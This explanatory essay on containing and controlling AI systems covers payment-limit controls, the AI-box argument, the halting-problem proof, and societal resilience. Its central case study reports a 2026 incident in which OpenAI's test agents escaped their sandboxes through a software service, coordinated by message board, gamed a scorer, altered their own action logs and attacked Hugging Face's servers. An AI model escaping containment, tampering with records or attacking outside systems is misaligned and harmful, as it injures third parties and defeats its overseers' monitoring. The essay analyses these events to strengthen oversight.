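The company that let a model approve payments of up to £20,000 could use five of these methods. One is least privilege, which means giving each user only the access their task requires. The company would disconnect the model from company email, so the model could no longer write to suppliers or read old messages to learn who approves what. The model could read invoices and delivery notes, and pay only suppliers on a list that the finance manager controls.

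A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something breaks. If the model in an invoice-payment system returns an unreadable answer, or the connection to the bank drops, no money leaves the account and the invoice goes to a clerk.

A circuit breaker stops operations when they cross a fixed threshold. Stock markets got new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The company's circuit breaker is a small separate program that blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £60,000.

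The company also makes payments reversible. The bank holds each one for 24 hours, and the clerk can cancel it during that time.

Finally, an accountant audits the model's work every Friday by comparing 50 randomly chosen payments with the goods that arrived. If 4 percent of payments are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent. If only 1 percent are wrong, the chance falls to about 39 percent. The audit is likely to catch frequent misconduct but could easily miss a single large theft, so the company also needs the daily limit. Auditors who test a model before deployment face another difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in the tests more often.

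With these limits, the model could misdirect at most £300,000 in a five-day week, all of it to suppliers the company knows. The company can calculate this without knowing anything about the model's aims.

The calculation fails if the model can change the supplier list or the circuit breaker. If both run on one server, a model that takes over the server bypasses both at once, so the company should keep the circuit breaker somewhere the model can't reach, such as at the bank.

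These limits also make the model less useful. An urgent order from a new supplier has to wait for the finance manager, and on a busy day the circuit breaker will block legitimate payments. The checks also use up some of the time the company meant to save the clerk by giving the model authority.

### The argument against boxes

People who worry about superintelligence have long debated a much stricter kind of containment. They imagine a system on a computer with no network connection, in a guarded room, where it can only answer typed questions. The classic argument against relying on such a box runs as follows:

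1. People keep the system because they want its answers.
2. An answer is useful only if someone may act on it.
3. A useful system can therefore affect the world through the people who consult it.
4. A sufficiently capable system can use this influence to get out, or to get what it wants without leaving.
5. Therefore no box is both useful and safe.

Yudkowsky tested step 4 informally in 2002. He played the AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer who was confident of never letting it out played the gatekeeper. The first two volunteers let him out. He won one of three later games, which had more money at stake. He never published the conversations, and five games are too few to learn much from, but they show that a confident gatekeeper can give in even to a human.

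The first three steps are sound. Step 4 is weaker because it ignores how much the system can express. Suppose engineers have designed two safe bridges and ask the system only which will last longer. It can only name one of them, so the worst it can do is make them build the less durable bridge. If it could write a page of free text instead, it could include an argument or a design that nobody had anticipated.

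A very narrow channel can still be valuable. Mathematicians could ask the system for a formal proof, have a simple program check it, and delete the proof unread. They would learn only that the theorem is true, but for an important theorem that might be enough.

| What people take from the system | Benefit | Worst use of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two safe options | They get the better option | They get the worse option |
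| Confirmation that a proof passed a check | They know the theorem is true | They get no proof |
| Free text | They get advice, designs and explanations | The text persuades or misleads them |
| Actions through tools and accounts | They no longer have to do the work | The harm happens before anyone reads anything |

The conclusion in step 5 is therefore too strong, because some boxes can be both useful and fairly safe. But most buyers of AI want what the last two rows offer. A better version of the argument is that people trade away some safety each time they widen the channel to get more work out of the system.

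### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried to prove mathematically that containment is impossible in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They asked whether a program could examine any other program and its input, and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.

Their proof relies on a result that Turing published in 1936. He showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written a checker that could do this. Someone else could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, the program runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

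Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a perfect test for harm exists.
2. Take any program P and ask whether it stops.
3. Write a new program that runs P sealed off from the world, so that P itself can't hurt anyone, and does something harmful if P ever finishes.
4. The new program causes harm if P stops, and otherwise causes none.
5. By testing the new program for harm, we would learn whether P stops.
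6. No program can find this out for every P, so the perfect test can't exist.

They apply this to superintelligence because such a system could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They argue that to contain it strictly, people would have to work out in advance what all those programs would do.

The proof is valid, but it applies only to a test that has to be right about every possible program. It also doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. Nobody can write a perfect test for the programs that schoolchildren write either, yet a teacher can easily see that a program which adds two numbers and stops is harmless. Engineers can use a test that rejects every program it can't prove safe. Such a test will reject many harmless programs but need never accept a harmful one.

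Containment also doesn't require anyone to predict what a system will do. The payment company can make the model submit a form with a supplier, an amount and an invoice number. A short program rejects the form if the supplier isn't on the list or the amount exceeds £20,000. A programmer can check every line of that program, however complicated the model is. If the model runs for too long without submitting anything, the company can switch it off without knowing whether it would ever have stopped.

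The theorem therefore rules out a single safety test that works for all programs, but it does not rule out safely confining a particular system by restricting its outputs. The software and hardware that enforce those restrictions may still have flaws that a capable system can find.

### Control without alignment

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that control without alignment is possible, is not especially hard, and requires no scientific breakthroughs. In their original essay, they call boxing a vastly superior mind "a terrifying prospect". They think control will be much easier than that because they expect AI systems not to be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

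They also argue that relying on alignment can make containment worse. In a passage Alexander quotes in his AI Futures Project reply, they say a model needs a lot of information about users to judge whether their requests are harmful. Giving the model so much user data would violate least privilege, and someone might steal the data.

They allow for exceptions. Competition might be so intense that companies neglect control, or a company might be so large that its failure would harm everyone before it went out of business. They also concede that an agent might escape from an inconspicuous user and copy itself, which is what the pessimists fear most, but they treat this as a misalignment problem.

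Alexander agrees that control should be part of any safety plan, but thinks it suits the early period, when AI systems are close to human level. Even a mediocre control system could then buy time to find something better, as it does in one version of the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects ordinary computer security to fail against much more capable systems because it relies on three assumptions:

- People know which programs are on their side. Nobody worries that a spam filter is plotting against its owner.
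- Attackers spend much less on any one target than a government could.
- Attackers never escape the legal system entirely, or replace it.

Alexander borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password protects people against everyone else, but nothing they do will stop Mossad. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy to relying on HTTPS, the ordinary encryption of web traffic, against Mossad. He would rather not have such an enemy, and for AI that means alignment. He points out that the CIA no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry that its employees might be Russian spies.

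The comparison with spies also supports containment. Intelligence agencies check their employees' loyalty because security systems fail. They also restrict each employee to the secrets they need, in case someone disloyal passes the checks. An AI developer has even more reason to do both, since nobody can yet verify a model's aims reliably. Alexander is probably right that containment becomes less reliable as systems become more capable, but his argument doesn't show how capable they must be before this becomes a problem. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that the difficulties start well below superintelligence.

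### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied it, and this service had a limited connection to the internet.

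The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. People who make the boxing argument usually assume that a system will escape by persuading a human gatekeeper. These agents got out through software instead, but as in the boxing argument, the way out existed because they needed some connection to be useful.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories and some other private data.

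The attack came out of attempts to cheat on the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test scored them. Many already had a way to produce the answers, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so the attack could not improve their scores.

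Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause of the incident. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed. Many agents kept trying increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. A useful fail-safe would have let an agent report that a task seemed impossible and stop without penalty.

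OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report, shows what its staff saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and there was forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led them to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
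| 5 July | After an outage, they found that someone had taken over the software service | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the test and investigated |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed, and first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

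Hugging Face noticed the attack first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and investigated it largely with its own AI. It had found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement the following day.

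Recovery took longer. OpenAI rebuilt the systems that the agents had taken over and removed the software service from its test environment. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. Even a developer that wants to switch off its own model may not immediately know everywhere the model is running.

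### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI had run the test without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It also wasn't using the monitors that read models' written reasoning, although it used them on much of its other work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In another experiment, giving models ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software made them over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside the task.

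These results suggest that known safeguards could have prevented the breach. But OpenAI is judging its own safeguards after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. They spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published.

They also found that agents had altered part of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. An auditor who relies on a record that the agent can edit may miss the actions that matter, so the company in the payment example should get its records from the bank.

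OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls because nobody should assume that any single control is fully reliable. In July, many agents used the same credentials to reach the same service, so a flaw that one agent found could help hundreds of others. OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more strictly, but it concluded, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

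The agents' behaviour supports that conclusion. Some found the message board, recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. One had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to do so, gave it permission. If more of them had refused, the same flaws in the sandbox would have led to less damage. Alignment can therefore reduce the number of attacks that containment has to stop, even when alignment is too unreliable to replace containment.

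### Finding gaps and reporting breaches

Developers still need to find out what their models would do if they had a chance to misbehave. They can test this with simulated targets instead of real ones. If the simulation is properly sealed, a model that attacks something outside its task harms nobody.

A sandbox that contains a model today may not contain it next month. OpenAI warns in its technical report that gaps often open by accident, through human error or several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is therefore investing in using its own models to test its sandboxes continuously with simulated attacks. Such tests help only if the attacking model reports the gaps it finds.

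When a barrier fails, the people affected need to hear about it quickly. Suppose an AI agent copied patients' records from a health service in June, and the service learned of it only in September. For three months, the service could not investigate, close the gap or warn the patients.

Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after the main attack ended. OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. When the two companies compared their findings, they saw that they were probably investigating the same incident.

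### Whether containment is easy or hopeless

The agents that attacked Hugging Face misunderstood how the test scored them, got in one another's way, and relied partly on passwords that people had left in public. They still escaped an environment that one of the world's leading AI developers had built to hold them, which is strong evidence that containment is not easy.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI did not follow their advice. Agents shared credentials, the best monitors were off, and staff let the test continue after an alert. This is a fair defence of the methods they recommend, since nothing in the record suggests that stopping these agents required a scientific breakthrough. But control also has to work in organisations that make mistakes and want results quickly. If a company with OpenAI's expertise and resources leaves such gaps, a small company that buys an agent to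 manage its accounts will probably leave more.

The July breach also counts against the view that people are helpless. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and both removed the agents' access. The attack clearly violated one of Alexander's three assumptions, that people know who is on whose side, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. Their numbers and persistence also cast doubt on his assumption about attackers' resources. But the agents still depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and they had not escaped the legal system or replaced it.

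This offers only limited reassurance about more capable systems. We know about this breach because someone noticed it, and we can't count any that went unnoticed. OpenAI also found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. A system that tried to hide from people would be harder to catch. One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

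Capable agents will sometimes find a flaw, so barriers have to delay them long enough for people to respond. In July the agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers. They then took less than 13 hours to go from one compromised part of its systems to administrator access across several. OpenAI's staff noticed eight days after the first commands ran there, and by then the attack was over.

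OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If its monitors had raised such an alert a day before the breach, staff following this rule would have had plenty of time to pause the agents. But when staff did receive an alert on 27 June, they traced it to the right test and let the agents continue.

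## Resilience: withstanding and adapting to harm

If an AI system gets past both its overseers and its barriers, how much harm it does depends largely on people who had no part in building it. After the July attack, Hugging Face had engineers who could investigate the intrusion and replace the stolen credentials. A small water company may have no such engineers, only one person who looks after both the computers and the phones.

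### Four ways to reduce one harm

Suppose a water company supplies 200,000 people, and attackers using AI try to break into its pumping system ten times a year. Two attempts succeed, and each cuts off everyone's water for ten days. The company can reduce the harm at four stages:

- **Resistance** makes an attack less likely to succeed. The company disconnects the pump controls from its office email, which halves the number of break-ins.
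- **Absorption** keeps essential services running during an attack. Engineers divide the network into four zones with separate controls, so a break-in stops only one of them.
- **Recovery** restores normal service. With spare controllers and staff who practise running the pumps by hand, an outage lasts two days instead of ten.
- **Adaptation** changes the system so that later attacks do less harm. Engineers trace each break-in, fix the flaw and warn other water companies, which halves the number of break-ins again.

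| Measures in place | Break-ins a year | People cut off each time | Days without water | Person-days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 200,000 | 10 | 4,000,000 |
| Resistance | 1 | 200,000 | 10 | 2,000,000 |
| Resistance and absorption | 1 | 50,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| Resistance, absorption and recovery | 1 | 50,000 | 2 | 100,000 |
| All four | 0.5 | 50,000 | 2 | 50,000 |

Together, the measures reduce the harm eightyfold because their effects multiply, though none reduces it more than fivefold alone. They also work whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped AI agent. But if all four zones run the same software, one flaw may let an attacker stop them all. Spare controllers also won't help people who have already drunk water that attackers poisoned.

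*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures for adapting to AI by where they interrupt the path from a capability to the damage it causes. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. None of the three changes what AI can do or who has access to it. Bernardi and colleagues also support restrictions on dangerous capabilities, but expect them to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

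They apply the scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. For avoidance, regulators could keep AI out of some high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. For defence, institutions could audit important decisions before acting on them. For remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical posts. Remedy is the weakest part, because it works only while the agencies can still overrule the systems, and a gradual loss of control would erode that ability.

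### Measuring how prepared a society is

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure whether they work. To do this, a government needs to know how well prepared the country already is.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is a country's ability to respond during and just after a shock, which depends partly on how many security professionals it can call on. Adaptive capacity is its ability to make longer-term changes, such as improving security standards and training.

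They tried the framework on Australia using public data, and found room for improvement in the country's medical stockpiles, its screening of purchases that could be used for chemical or biological weapons, and its government's cybersecurity. They gave no overall score because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience. They also considered a category for loss of control, but thought the definitions were too undeveloped to measure it.

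In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They looked for evidence of 16 indicators in 21 public Microsoft documents. Microsoft wrote most about resilience measures that also help sell products, such as security tools and agent identity verification. It wrote less about obligations that could cost it money, including emergency shutdowns, compensation and public incident reports. This pattern is what we would expect from its commercial incentives, though Microsoft may do more than it publishes, and one company can't represent an industry.

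Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Organisations have fairly mature procedures for responding to cyberattacks, for example, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. The reductions in the water company's table are assumed, and for most real measures nobody has comparable figures from AI incidents. Much of the case for resilience therefore rests on how people adapted to earlier technologies.

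### Learning from crashes and worms

Commercial flying is a strong example of successful adaptation. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated that between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, which made flying about 39 times safer. On average, the risk halved roughly every nine years.

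Better engines and instruments made flying safer, and so did institutions that learned from failure. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created the agency that became the FAA. Regulators required flight recorders, and independent investigators published the causes of crashes. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Six weeks after the near miss, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain. In 1976 the FAA and NASA started a confidential system through which pilots from any airline could report such errors. The 737 MAX crashes show that these institutions can still fail.

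Computer security improved less smoothly. In November 1988 a student released a worm that infected perhaps 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Within weeks the US government funded a centre to coordinate responses to such incidents. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, although Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier. Microsoft later began releasing fixes on a monthly schedule, and in 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall by default.

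Defenders also got better at finding flaws before attackers did. Netscape began paying outsiders to report bugs in its browser in 1995. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin had already developed fuzzing, which feeds a program random input to see whether it breaks, and used it to crash at least a quarter of the Unix utilities they tested. Google has offered free automated fuzzing to open-source projects since 2016, and by August 2023 this had helped them find and fix more than 10,000 security flaws.

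In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that societies can absorb even superhuman tools for finding flaws. Attackers could download the same tools as defenders, but defenders knew their own systems better and had fuller access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Attacks were still causing harm in May 2017, when WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. Microsoft had published the fix two months earlier, but nearly thirty years after the first major worm, many organisations still weren't installing available defences.

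### Acting early and acting late

People have sometimes acted before most of the harm occurred. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. Countries have since phased out nearly 99 percent of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, more than half a century after the treaty.

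The year 2000 computer bug is less useful as evidence. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting programs that stored only the last two digits of the year, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. But some countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so it is hard to know how much of the work was necessary.

Societies have adapted slowly to social media. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. In 2018 it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar, which more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled since August 2017. The European Union's main law on harmful content took full effect only in 2024, and in December 2025 Australia began requiring platforms to keep out children under 16. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health.

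Aviation did better partly because crashes are obvious and flight recorders help investigators find the cause. A teenager may be depressed for many reasons, so a company can always point to another one. But knowing the cause isn't enough. British researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but England didn't ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007.

Aviation and computer security also gave people many failures to learn from, none large enough to end the industry. Governments had no such series of failures with ozone, but they had a sound chemical theory, few manufacturers to regulate and substitutes for the gases. They also had time, because the damage took decades to build up.

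Cyberattacks by AI agents resemble the aviation case in that they happen often and leave records, although OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' attack. Gradual dependence on AI is more like the social media case. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's role in causing harm is often indirect and diffuse, much more so than that of cigarettes.

### How much time there is to adapt

AI may leave less time than any of these examples. When a leading developer first builds a model with a dangerous skill, few people can use it. Later, others build models with the same skill and release them for anyone to download. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can see what is coming and prepare. The period of exposure is what remains:

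exposure = time needed to adapt − delay before the capability spreads

If water companies need 12 months to secure their systems and the capability spreads after 4, they are exposed for 8 months.

The four-month figure is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If this applies to Epoch's general measure, the true lag is nearer eight months. With the same 12 months of work, exposure would therefore last between four and nine months.

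The formula treats every company as unprotected until the last day. Suppose instead that companies finish at a steady rate over the 12 months. After four months a third are safe, and the exposed share falls from two thirds to zero over the next eight. If A is the time needed to adapt and L is the delay, the average company is exposed for

(A − L)² / 2A

The average company is exposed for about 2.7 months with a four-month delay, and about 1.3 months with a delay of six and a half months. The extra two and a half months cut exposure by more than half because they protect companies while most are still unprepared. If the work took two years instead of one, a four-month delay would leave the average company exposed for 8.3 months, about three times as long as in the one-year case.

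Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of powerful open models, and that researchers could lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous skills, so that defenders start earlier. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking.

Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that people can't control. The formula suggests one reason. A developer's own model has a dangerous skill as soon as training produces it, so the delay can be zero. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before outsiders could have prepared for the test's results. People have a buffer against such a system only if they adapt before the developer builds it, or if the developer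 keeps it securely contained while they adapt.

### Resilience or restriction

People who think the buffer is too short often favour nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could, for example, license developers or ban open-weight models above some level of capability.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay but asks what follows if they are wrong. He points out that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI that improves itself might quickly gain alarming new abilities. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he concludes that AI is abnormal because even its developers don't know what skills will emerge, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling overly dangerous products.

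In their 2026 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, places the burden on toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They don't reject all such measures, but they think each of these features calls for a stronger justification. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

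They also doubt that nonproliferation would work. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and it was feasible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is scarce. AI has no equally scarce ingredient. Toner imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. An AI skill that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good home computer in a couple of years, so a ban on that skill would have to cover more and more people.

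Restrictions can also fail all at once. If governments relied on keeping models scarce, one cheaper training method or one theft could make the capability widely available, and unprepared hospitals would have no other protection. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen the hospitals themselves, by paying people to find flaws in their systems and using AI to test those systems. They would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

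This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but the comparison with fuzzers is less convincing. A fuzzer finds input that crashes a program, but a person still has to turn the crash into a way in, decide what to do next and avoid the defenders. OpenAI's agents did much of this themselves in July, so the fact that societies absorbed fuzzers doesn't show that they can absorb such agents.

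Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done too little to build resilience, which requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to act. They write that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this. Restricting a few AI companies is politically easier. Each organisation also has a reason to leave the work to others. A water company that investigates a flaw and publishes the fix pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other companies. Resilience may be the better policy, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but it depends on governments doing much more than they have so far.

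Some kinds of resilience may conflict with control. In the earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that most resilience measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, will help however AI develops. But they also favour competition and open model releases, which let more defenders use AI, though they accept that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments could change course by stopping further releases, but they couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

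A limited delay and a programme of hardening support each other. The calculation for the water companies shows that a few more months can prevent a lot of exposure if the companies use them to secure their pumps. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the attacks.

### Whether past success will repeat

The fact that no technology has wiped out humanity is only weak evidence that such a catastrophe was unlikely, because if one had happened, nobody would be left to study it. This weakens the optimists' argument that people will probably adapt to AI because they have adapted to every powerful technology so far.

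Even without this bias, the record would be too short to rule out a serious risk. Suppose we list 20 powerful technologies, none of which destroyed civilisation, and treat AI as a typical addition to the list. If each technology had carried a 14 percent risk, the chance of surviving all 20 would have been about 5 percent. The record therefore makes a risk much above 14 percent unlikely, but a risk of 10 percent would fit it fairly well.

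Survivors can still study near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Both safeguards and luck of this kind helped the world get through the Cold War. Disasters that people survived also remain visible despite the bias, so we can compare them with the successes.

A second difficulty is that most of these technologies did not work against the people who used them. Gravity doesn't change when engineers improve a wing, so a solved problem in aviation tends to stay solved. The Code Red worm kept trying the same flaw after Microsoft had fixed it, whereas an AI agent that fails to get in one way can look for another. Spies and criminals are a closer comparison because they also respond to defences. People have limited the harm from both, but with police and engineers who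 were at least as capable as their opponents.

People have also usually adapted after harm began. Thompson lists coal mining among the industries that went through "safety chaos" before regulation brought order. In 1907, the worst year on record, more than 3,200 American coal miners died, and Congress created the Bureau of Mines three years later. Trial and error works only if people can still correct the error. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could become permanent if nobody stops them early, and their three-step cycle would then be too slow however well people ran it.

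People can sometimes learn enough from small failures to prevent a large one, as they do from pilots' confidential reports. The breaches of 2026 may serve the same purpose, but their lessons will apply to stronger systems only if those systems fail in similar ways. A system that hid its preparations would also leave no minor incidents to study.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could lead to permanent catastrophe, treat the record of aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as a good reason for caution about predictions of disaster. But they argue that it shows only that institutions can improve, and not that safeguards will be adequate in any particular case. They describe the problem as a gap:

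G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that matter, and C_control for people's ability to understand, limit and stop AI systems. Suppose C_AI rises from 10 to 30 while C_control rises from 8 to 20. Control is now two and a half times what it was, but the gap has grown from 2 to 10. These numbers are only illustrative, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. Even if control kept pace with capability, it might have been inadequate from the start.

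They are equally strict with pessimists. Someone who predicts a permanent catastrophe has to explain how the failure begins, how it spreads, why nobody stops it and why people never recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the others, and it is much easier to show that a failure could spread than to show that nobody could ever repair the damage.

A society could also recover from every failure and still lose control. Suppose the water company lets an AI system run its pumps and restarts the system after each outage because that restores the water fastest. Outages become shorter, so the company is more resilient by the usual measure. But its staff may no longer be able to do the job by hand, like the staff of the electricity company that relied on AI for ten years. To notice this, the water company would have to measure how long it could supply water with the system switched off.

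## Keeping the ability to stop

People could lose control of AI even if every system did what its owner asked. This could happen at a water company, for example, if the staff forgot how to run the pumps by hand.

### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to a whole civilisation. Their argument has six steps:

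1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
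5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Step 2 is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society that didn't need people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and about 70 percent of GDP is consumer spending. A customer can buy coffee mainly because an employer needs her work and pays her for it. Governments also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

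History supports this step only in part. Slave owners depended on the labour of enslaved people and gave them no say, so people gain influence from their work only if they can withhold it. Few employers need pensioners, yet pensioners have a lot of influence in many democracies because they vote and own property. Norway has remained a democracy while earning much of its public income from oil and gas, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work. Laws and habits can evidently protect people whose labour isn't needed, at least while many others in their society still do necessary work.

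Step 3 relies on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies with strict human oversight will lose business to companies that let AI make more decisions. They also expect people to stop learning skills that AI will soon replace. A student who thinks machines will do accounting in ten years has little reason to train as an accountant now, so the people who could take over when a system fails may be gone before the system is good enough to work without them.

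People could lose their say over how the economy uses its resources even as their incomes rose for years, so the change might not look like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get land, energy or food because AI systems can use those resources more profitably. The argument is much stronger for relative disempowerment, because the absolute kind would require people to lose their property and legal protection as well as their jobs.

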